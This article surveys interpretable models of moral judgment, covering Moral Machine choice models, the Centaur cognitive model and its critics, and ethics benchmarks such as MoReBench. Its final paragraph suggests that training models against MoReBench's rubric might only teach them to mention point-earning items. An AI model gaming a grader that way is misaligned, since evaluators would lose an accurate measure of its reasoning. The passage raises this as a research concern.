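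A choice model adds its terms on the log-odds scale, so the size of the missing term is the difference between the observed and predicted log-odds. The 77.9% of visitors who saved the woman correspond to log-odds of ln(0.779 / 0.221) = 1.26, and the choice model's prediction of 41.1% corresponds to ln(0.411 / 0.589) = −0.36. A "humans against animals" term of 1.62 would close the gap. Adding the same 1.62 to the model's predicted log-odds for four other dilemmas gives the results below.

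| Person crossing illegally | Visitors who saved the person | Choice model | Choice model plus 1.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | 77.9% | 41.1% | 77.9% |
| Baby in a stroller | 82.6% | 42.5% | 78.9% |
| Male doctor | 68.8% | 30.7% | 69.1% |
| Man | 69.2% | 30.8% | 69.2% |
| Old woman | 67.0% | 30.6% | 69.0% |

The 1.62 comes from the first row alone, but it brings the other four predictions to within 4 points of what visitors did, so one term corrects a whole group of errors. The term would help less elsewhere, because the researchers picked these examples from the choice model's worst failures. They also refit every weight when they add a term, so the fitted value would not be exactly 1.62.

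In their larger study, Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to 15.2 million decisions and made four rounds of repairs. The number of weights in each round can be worked out from the list of terms in the final model.

| Stage | What the researchers added | Weights | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 22 | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Round 1 | Six contrasts, such as humans against animals and old against young | 28 | 76.0% | 0.823 |
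| Round 2 | Finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 43 | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| Round 3 | Each contrast combined with the crossing signal or the car's path | 127 | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| Round 4 | Each contrast combined with both | 211 | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | | Over 3,000 | 76.8% | 0.833 |

The final choice model is as accurate as the network, although its AUC is still slightly lower. Both are less accurate than the lookup table, but the table's 80.4% is inflated. If the data contain more predictable patterns, this network can't help find them.

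Agrawal and colleagues also tried a purely statistical way of finding new terms. They started with 1,562 terms, including combinations of two or three of the original features, and repeatedly removed those that had no clear effect. The resulting model had 181 terms and an accuracy of 75.8%, slightly below that of the 28-weight model from round 1. The procedure could not discover "humans against animals", which a person looking at the dilemmas can see immediately, because that contrast depends on all the characters on both sides at once. The researchers estimate that it is at least as complex as a combination of 20 features.

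### Is the repaired model still readable?

The final model is much harder to read than the initial one. Each of its 211 terms has a name, but 84 of them combine three conditions. For example, one term applies when the choice is between humans and animals, the car is heading for the humans, and the humans are crossing legally.

Individual weights can also mislead. A dog has a weight of 0.333 and a man 0.339, which makes them look almost equally valuable. The preference for humans is in separate terms, including one of 1.034 that applies to any choice between humans and animals. Even that number means little on its own, because the car is always heading for either the humans or the animals, and the model has a separate term for each possibility. Many different sets of weights could therefore produce the same predictions.

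This makes the model harder to edit. To apply the German commission's rule against using age, a developer could change a few character weights in the original choice model. The final model has seven contrasts that involve age, each with nine terms, so the developer would have to deal with 63 more weights.

The 43-weight model from round 2 may be a better compromise. It achieves two-thirds of the improvement in accuracy, and the last 0.4 points require another 168 weights. Researchers can use the opaque model to see how much accuracy remains to be gained, but they still have to decide when a gain is too small to justify a model that is harder to read.

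### Testing the discoveries on new people

A pattern found by searching one dataset may not hold in others. Agrawal and colleagues therefore preregistered predictions about three patterns and tested them on about 2,000 people recruited online.

The first pattern was that the term favoring humans over animals made predictions worse when the human was a criminal, so the researchers gave those dilemmas a separate term. In the experiment, participants chose between saving a dog and saving one person, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. Depending on the car's path and the crossing signal, 63–78% saved the criminal, while 79–91% saved the other people. Participants saved the criminal less often in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points.

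Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanization, meaning that people deny criminals a protection they give other humans. The experiment alone doesn't establish this, because participants never chose between a criminal and another person and may simply have valued criminals less in general. The argument for dehumanization comes from the choice model, which already had a low weight for criminals and still needed the extra term. Also, in every version, most participants in the experiment saved the criminal. Visitors to the Moral Machine were harsher, and most of them saved the dog in three of the six versions.

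The second pattern concerned children who cross illegally. Suppose people choose between saving a girl and saving an old woman, and then another woman joins each side. A weighted sum makes the same prediction in both cases, because it adds the same amount to each side. Moral Machine visitors also chose similarly in both cases, except when the girl's side was crossing illegally. In one such version, 66% saved the girl when she was alone, but only 53% did when a woman was with her. Visitors may have excused the child, but not the adult, for crossing illegally.

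In the experiment, three of the four differences the researchers predicted were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons they expected to show no difference showed none. However, the results table shows participants saving the child more often when an adult was present, which contradicts both the prediction and the text of the paper. The column headings may be swapped, but until someone checks the raw data, this finding is less secure than the other two.

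The third pattern concerned crossings with no signal, where nobody can tell whether a pedestrian is breaking the law. When the car was heading for someone people tended to favor, such as a woman rather than a man, participants treated the missing signal as halfway between legal and illegal. They did not give less favored people the same benefit of the doubt. When the car was heading for a man and a woman was on the other side, 14% saved the man, well below the halfway point of 25%. All eight of the researchers' predictions about this pattern were correct.

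These experiments support the method as a way to discover how people judge, but they don't show that we should act on what it finds. Although the model predicts better once it treats criminals as less deserving of protection, a carmaker would still need a moral reason to program a car that way.

### Centaur and automated repairs

Few researchers have millions of judgments with which to train a network, but they can instead apply a general model of human behavior to a small study without further training. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe such a model, Centaur, which they made by training an open language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the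 experiments they compared. Binz and colleagues also report that it predicted Moral Machine decisions well, although its training data did not include them.

To show how Centaur could help improve an interpretable model, Binz and colleagues used a non-moral study with fewer than 100 participants. Participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, whose reliability ranged from 90% to 60%, approved of them. Binz and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate the hypothesis that people pick the product with more approvals and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They turned this rule into a model and scored it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

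They then inspected the ten answers on which Centaur outperformed the rule by the most. In these cases, people had chosen a product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies:

$$V = \sigma\,(x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.25x_3 + 0.125x_4) + (1-\sigma)(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)$$

Here $x_1$ is 1 if the most reliable expert approves and 0 if not, $x_2$ to $x_4$ are defined the same way for the other experts, and $\sigma$ (which no longer stands for noise) is the weight a person puts on reliability. Suppose only the best expert approves of product A, while the second and third approve of product B. The original rule always picks B. With the new formula, A has a value of 1 and B a value of 2 − 1.25$\sigma$, so someone with a $\sigma$ above 0.8 is more likely to pick A. This model scored 71.7, slightly better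 than Centaur, and people can still read it.

*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus et al., 2025) automated the repairs on the same product study. Its program finds the answers that Centaur predicts better than the current model does, then gives them and the model's code to another language model, Qwen3-32B, which rewrites the code. The researchers ran the program ten times from each of three simple strategies, with five rounds per run. The final models had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best scored 71.7. Many gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, much like the formula the researchers had already found by hand. Results varied considerably between runs, so someone would still need to compare the models and choose one.

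Automating the choice of new features would also remove a useful check on models of moral judgment. Agrawal and colleagues prefer that people choose the features, partly because people can reject meaningless ones. They cite machine-learning models that appeared to read medical images well but relied on details specific to each hospital. An automated system might add a term that devalues criminals because it improves predictions, without anyone considering whether it belongs in the model.

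### Does it matter that Centaur doesn't explain anything?

Psychologists have strongly criticized Centaur. In a commentary also called *Centaur*, Bowers and colleagues argue that the model has not faced severe tests and that it responds implausibly to simple changes or absurd instructions. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, they found in tests that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. They add that even if a model behaved exactly like a person, psychologists might learn nothing from it about why people behave as they do.

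*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) similarly objects that Centaur specifies no mechanisms of thought, and argues that the model could probably learn to fit data no human would produce, such as better memory for longer lists. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) found that other language models could sometimes match people's choices in a learning experiment about as well as Centaur, without being trained on it. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model works the way people do.

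These are good reasons to reject Centaur as a theory of the mind, but scientific regret minimization doesn't require it to be one. The explanation comes from the interpretable model, and the opaque model only has to identify what is predictable. Musslick (2025) likewise argues that a simulated participant that behaves realistically is useful even if it doesn't explain human behavior.

The closest thing to a reply is Oh and Gobet's *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026). They accept that models like Centaur are not theories of cognition, and propose using them to estimate how much of people's behavior any theory could predict. They trained 14 smaller language models on Centaur's data and tested whether the models used the details of each experiment or merely continued the pattern of a person's earlier choices. Hiding what participants saw and the feedback they received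 removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance, so earlier choices alone can't account for the models' success.

But the models were much less reliable on unfamiliar experiments. All 14 beat the best language model that lacked this training on familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 new ones. Oh and Gobet conclude that estimates from such models can be trusted for the kinds of experiments in the training data but have not been validated for other kinds. Most moral dilemmas would fall into the second group.

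Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested Centaur on moral judgments. They altered the meaning of 30 short scenarios by changing a few letters or words in each. For example, a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". Americans rated the first act −2.9 on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical) and the second 0.5. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between Centaur's ratings and people's was 0.99 for the original wording and 0.61 for the new one. People's ratings moved by 2.2 points on average and Centaur's by 1.25.

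Some of the new scenarios were bizarre, including one about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and people disagreed more about them, which may account for part of the drop. But Llama, the language model that Binz and colleagues used to build Centaur, had a correlation of 0.64 on the new wording, so training on psychology experiments apparently didn't help.

If Centaur misses a moral distinction, researchers can't use it to discover that their own model misses it too. If they stopped improving their model once it matched Centaur, they would stop too early. They could guard against this by first checking that Centaur predicts new moral judgments better than their model does. This check would require new answers from people, though far fewer than training a new network would.

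## Can an interpretable model serve as a benchmark for other ethics systems?

An interpretable model can serve as a baseline that other ethics systems should beat. Logistic regression has already been used this way in the kidney studies. Serving as a standard that other systems should match is much harder, because every disagreement with the model then counts as the other system's mistake. Aijaz and colleagues worry that a model with weak predictions can't be a practical benchmark, but they don't provide an interpretable model as either a baseline or a standard. Their benchmark is a test set, and the classifier they tried on it is largely opaque.

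### A test set of 15 ethical theories

The 450 cases include first-person stories from Moral Compass, a larger dataset that some of the same researchers built from online forum posts and published in 2025. Each case has a label naming one of 15 ethical theories, with 30 cases per theory. The theories belong to three families. Consequentialism judges acts by their results, deontology by duties and rights, and virtue ethics by character. Where the researchers couldn't find enough real stories for a theory, they had the language model DeepSeek write more.

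Their classifier predicts the label from three kinds of input:

- text embeddings, the 1,920 unlabeled numbers that three language models compute from each story
- context, such as how severe and lasting the consequences were, what the person intended, and which principles the act upheld or violated
- theory scores, for which DeepSeek divides one point among the three families (0.7 for deontology, 0.2 for consequentialism and 0.1 for virtue ethics, say), along with measures of how evenly it divided the point

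Three machine-learning models each make a prediction from these inputs, and a fourth combines the predictions. Three of the four are large collections of decision trees.

| Input | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 90 (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, context and theory scores | 88.9% | 80 |
| Without theory scores | 85.6% | 77 |
| Without context | 81.1% | 73 |
| Embeddings only | 77.8% | 70 |

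Aijaz and colleagues don't say how many cases they held out for testing. The last column is an inference from their percentages, which all match whole numbers of cases out of 90, a fifth of the 450.

Guessing would get 6 of the 90 cases right, so the classifier has clearly learned something about the labels. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its 88.9% accuracy runs from about 81% to 94%. The theory scores, which are central to the design, add only three correct answers. Even if the versions with and without these scores differed on just those three cases, all three would favor the same version a quarter of the time by chance. The ten-case advantage over embeddings alone is more convincing, because it is statistically significant unless the full classifier missed six or more cases that embeddings alone got right.

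A high score on this test is little evidence that a model can judge what is right. Aijaz and colleagues note that someone might withhold information to minimize harm, to follow an institution's rules or to protect a vulnerable person. The classifier predicts which theory fits, but not whether the person should have withheld the information. A model that chooses between kidney patients couldn't be scored on this test, because it outputs a patient rather than a theory. The dataset records a moral judgment for each case, but the reported experiments don't try to predict it.

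The score is also hard to interpret because DeepSeek both supplied the theory scores and wrote some of the cases, from a prompt that explained the theory each case should illustrate. A story written to illustrate divine command theory probably mentions God, which would make it easy to classify. Divine command theory was one of two theories that the classifier never confused with another. The classifier mostly confused theories in the same family, such as Aristotelian and Stoic virtue ethics.

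Those confusions might not be mistakes. Aijaz and colleagues want to show that several theories can apply to the same case, and they deliberately chose some theories that overlap. Yet they count an answer as correct only if it matches the single label given to the case. They don't report how often two philosophers would choose the same label, so the highest meaningful score is unknown. If philosophers agreed on only 85% of cases, a score of 89% might partly reflect one expert's labeling habits.

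The experiments also don't measure whether, or how much, interpretability reduces predictive power. The context features are readable, and adding them to the embeddings raised the number of correct answers from 70 to 77. But the researchers didn't try the context features alone in a short rule or a weighted sum. That experiment would have tested the trade-off they describe in their introduction.

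### A baseline to beat or a standard to match

A weak baseline can still be useful. In the kidney studies, comparison with logistic regression was enough to show that the opaque models' complexity did not make them more accurate at predicting real participants' choices. Beating a very weak baseline proves little, but using one doesn't penalize a system for being right.

An inaccurate model makes a poor benchmark because better systems lose points wherever they avoid its mistakes. METHAD, the hospital advisory system, gave the answer that ethicists expected in 75% of test cases. If METHAD were the benchmark, a system that always agreed with the ethicists would score 75%, while an exact copy of METHAD, mistakes included, would score 100%.

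A standard therefore needs an accuracy near the ceiling, at least if its purpose is to represent what people think. The best choice model for driverless cars comes fairly close, with a completeness of 84% to 96%. But using it as the standard would penalize a network for avoiding the model's mistake about the pregnant woman and the cat. Someone would therefore have to check the important cases individually, as well as the average accuracy. The interpretable systems for dilemmas in ordinary language, such as METHAD and COMETH, aren't close enough to the ceiling even on average.

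### Does the standard stay the same from day to day?

The judgments behind a standard also need to be stable. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions. In their second study, only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer to each of the six repeated cases every time.

They also tested how this instability affects models. They trained a separate model on each session's answers (about 60 at most), then used each model to predict every possible choice between two patients, of which there were 5.76 million in Study Two. The table shows how often two logistic regression models agreed.

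| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Different people, all sessions | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| Simulated person with a fixed rule, different sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |

If a hospital used one day's model of a doctor as the standard, another day's model of the same doctor would typically fail about 17% of the test. In Study Two, models of a perfectly consistent simulated person still disagreed 11% of the time, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine a rule exactly. The other 6 or 7 percentage points probably reflect real inconsistency in the doctor's answers.

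More answers would reduce the first problem but not the second. A model of the whole public might be steadier, since some changes of mind would cancel out others, but Boerstler and colleagues studied only individuals.

The instability is concentrated in close calls, and people almost never changed their answers to the easy cases. In the contested cases, they were more consistent when a weighted sum of their preferences put the two patients further apart (a correlation of 0.43). They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case, so haste probably doesn't explain those departures. This suggests ignoring disagreements with the standard where it gives both patients a similar value. Such cases are easy to find with a choice model.

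### Coverage, reasons and authority

A benchmark is useful only for the cases it covers. METHAD does not cover how to share scarce beds, and the data behind the kidney models included no patient with five dependents. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, call this the long tail problem, because the real world contains more rare situations than any dataset can include. Errors in these situations matter more for a car or a medical system, which could harm someone, than for a chess program, which can only lose a game.

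Whether a standard must also reflect how people reason depends on its use. Two kidney models with the same accuracy can explain a person's choices differently. The difference matters a great deal if researchers use the weights to judge another system's reasons or apply the model to unusual patients, but hardly at all if they use the standard only to predict choices in familiar cases.

The hardest condition for a benchmark to meet is authority, meaning that developers should have a reason to follow it. Even a choice model that predicted the public's answers perfectly would give a carmaker no reason to copy the public's view that criminals deserve less protection. One of the driverless-car models had to include that view to predict well. LaCroix and Luccioni object to using the Moral Machine's data as an ethics benchmark for the same reason.

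However, a model can have authority as a benchmark for reasons other than accuracy. A hospital's ethics committee could read a choice model's weights, remove the weight on drinking, raise the weight on waiting time and adopt the result as policy. Other systems at that hospital should then match the model because the committee was entitled to set the rule. The edited model would probably predict public opinion less well than the original, but that would not make it a worse benchmark for those systems.

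Aijaz and colleagues' worry about weak prediction applies to a model that represents opinion but not to one that encodes an adopted policy. Interpretability matters more for a policy, since a committee can't responsibly adopt a rule it can't read. The policy could still be bad, so matching it would show only that a system complies with the committee's decision, not that the system is ethical.

### Is there a right answer to test against?

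LaCroix and Luccioni argue that an ethics benchmark is impossible. A benchmark combines a dataset with a way of scoring, and scoring needs correct answers, or *ground truth*. Moral realists believe that such answers exist, because moral claims state facts that are true whatever anyone thinks. Emotivists, by contrast, think that "murder is wrong" expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false, and error theorists think that all such claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take a side, but they object that researchers who score a system's ethics assume realism, usually without noticing.

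They add that moral dilemmas are a particularly bad source of test questions. Philosophers design dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories or intuitions, so anyone who treats one option as correct misunderstands what the dilemma is for. Philippa Foot, for example, devised the trolley problem while writing about abortion, and it let readers think about the principle without being influenced by their existing views on abortion.

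The argument from realism seems too strong. English spelling is a convention, but teachers can still grade a spelling test. Similarly, a hospital can test whether a system follows its policy without settling whether moral facts exist. LaCroix and Luccioni would probably accept this, since they recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics" because researchers then have to say whose values they mean. Their objection defeats the claim that a system is "85% ethical" but not the claim that it matches a named group's judgments 85% of the time.

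The long tail argument also proves less than they conclude. It does show that a good score can't guarantee good behavior in situations the test left out. But that is true of any system that operates in the open world, including one that diagnoses disease, and people still find medical tests informative.

Aijaz and colleagues' test set partly avoids the objection because it covers whether a story appeals to duty or to consequences. That is a question about the story, so realists and emotivists can answer it in the same way. But the test set avoids the objection only because it doesn't test whether anything is right.

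### Grading reasons instead of verdicts

Another response is to stop scoring verdicts against a single correct answer. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose this in *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper from the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, after surveying 69 evaluations. Of these, 52 compared verdicts with a reference answer, 28 measured consistency, and only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable.

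One of their objections to reference answers is that combining people's judgments can produce contradictions. Suppose three people rank three kidney patients. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. A choice model gives each patient one value, so its ranking is always consistent. It could therefore match at most two of the three majority answers and would lose a point on the third.

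Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a system behaves like a reasonable person, which they describe with four conditions:

- its verdicts fall within an acceptable range
- it can justify them with adequate reasons
- it treats morally similar cases alike
- its mistakes are reasonable ones

They add that the reasons should be the ones the verdict is actually based on. None of the 69 evaluations checked this, and it is hard to establish for a language model.

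An interpretable choice model always gives the same verdict on the same features, and its weights are its real reasons for that verdict. But a rule that always gave the kidney to the richer patient would have both advantages, so someone still has to decide which verdicts and reasons are acceptable. That is easier than finding one correct answer to every dilemma, because people who disagree about whether being a parent or drinking heavily should count can agree that wealth shouldn't.

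Judging each verdict separately can also miss a pattern. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave four language models dilemmas between two important values, such as paying for worker safety or for reducing pollution. People tend to split about evenly on these. The models rated the choices as difficult but picked the first option in 52 of 60 trials. Either choice is reasonable, so no single answer would fail a test, but the near-unanimity suggests a hidden priority. It could also reflect a preference for whichever option comes first, since when no important value was at stake and the models took a side, they picked the first option 26 times and the second 3 times. Hubbard and colleagues propose replacing a single ethics score with separate badges for different abilities.

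Identifying the morally relevant facts is one such ability, but in most tests those facts have already been picked out. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had members of the public compare answers to moral dilemmas from six language models and from other people. They rated how well each answer identified the morally relevant facts, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and recognized missing information. On 12 published dilemmas, no model did significantly worse than laypeople on any of these five criteria. On 12 new stories that included irrelevant details, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek were significantly worse than laypeople at identifying the relevant facts.

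The irrelevant details may not explain the whole drop, because the models might have seen the published stories in training. Still, the result points to a limit on using interpretable models as benchmarks. A choice model is given its features by someone else, so it can't serve as a benchmark for how well another system identifies them.

Kilov and colleagues also found that the raters didn't prefer professional philosophers' answers to laypeople's. Philosophers may be no better at this task, or laypeople may not recognize better reasoning. In the second case, a panel of laypeople would be a poor standard for reasoning.

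### MoReBench

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 53 experts with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to write criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas, a person seeks advice, for instance about whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system must act by itself. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, each weighted from −3 (very harmful) to +3 (essential). A second expert reviewed each dilemma's criteria.

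The score is the share of the total weight that a response earns:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j |p_j|\, s_j}{\sum_j |p_j|}$$

where $p_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $s_j$ is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the list for the unappealing meal has only three criteria (these are invented): +3 for weighing honesty against the friend's feelings, +2 for suggesting what to say, and −3 for recommending an insult. A response that weighs the two values, suggests nothing and avoids the insult scores (3 + 3) / 8, or 75%.

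This is a weighted sum of named features, much like a choice model, but it grades reasoning instead of predicting a choice. People can read the rubric, but they can't read how the grader, a language model called GPT-oss-120b, decides whether a response meets each criterion. Its decisions only partly match those of human experts (an F1 score of 76%, where 100% would be a perfect match).

To check that the rubric doesn't favor one verdict, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. The scores separated poor reasoning from good, but according to *notes on morebench*, a LessWrong post, they were worse at separating medium-quality from high-quality reasoning.

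In the 2025 results, 14 models met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harm in their written reasoning but only 47.9% of those for weighing considerations against one another. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so had more chances to meet a criterion. On a separate set of 150 dilemmas, models had to reason within a given theory, whereas Aijaz and colleagues' classifier only has to name one. The models averaged 65.9% for Kantian ethics, 64.8% for utilitarianism and 58.0% for Aristotelian virtue ethics.

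The main objection is that the criteria are too specific. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that a good answer needn't mention every point an expert thought of. (Lazar also co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts*.) Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the 11,450 criteria in the public half of MoReBench broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should describe what most good answers would include; some, for example, combined several demands. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the changes, then scored the models' final answers against the original and revised criteria.

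| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (small) | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B (small) | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| Average of 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |

They also asked models to write criteria, as the experts had. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models covered 84–89% of the content of the experts' lists. Lists by four small models covered 81–86%, although those models' ordinary answers had scored only 53–58%. So a model with a low MoReBench score may still be able to list the considerations its answer left out.

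Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the original scores understate models' abilities, but the rewritten test may be too easy. Almost any test becomes easier when its criteria become more general, and both language models that revised the criteria were among those tested. Gemma, with 4 billion parameters, now scores within a point of GPT-5.4. Either small models reason about these dilemmas nearly as well as large ones, or the test no longer measures the difference. Researchers could check by applying the new criteria to the deliberately poor arguments that experts wrote for the original study. If those also scored close to 90, the rewriting would have made the test much less useful.

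It is also unclear what a good human score would be. Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody has given people the same task as the models. The closest comparison is the experts' arguments, whose scores of 0.53 and 0.55 look lower than every model's in the table. Those arguments were only about 500 words long and covered 30 dilemmas, so the gap may reflect differences in thoroughness more than in judgment.

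Training could further widen the gap between a model's score and the quality of its reasoning. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) describes a system that rewards models during training for meeting MoReBench's criteria. A model trained this way might reason better, or it might only learn to mention everything that earns points on the experts' lists.
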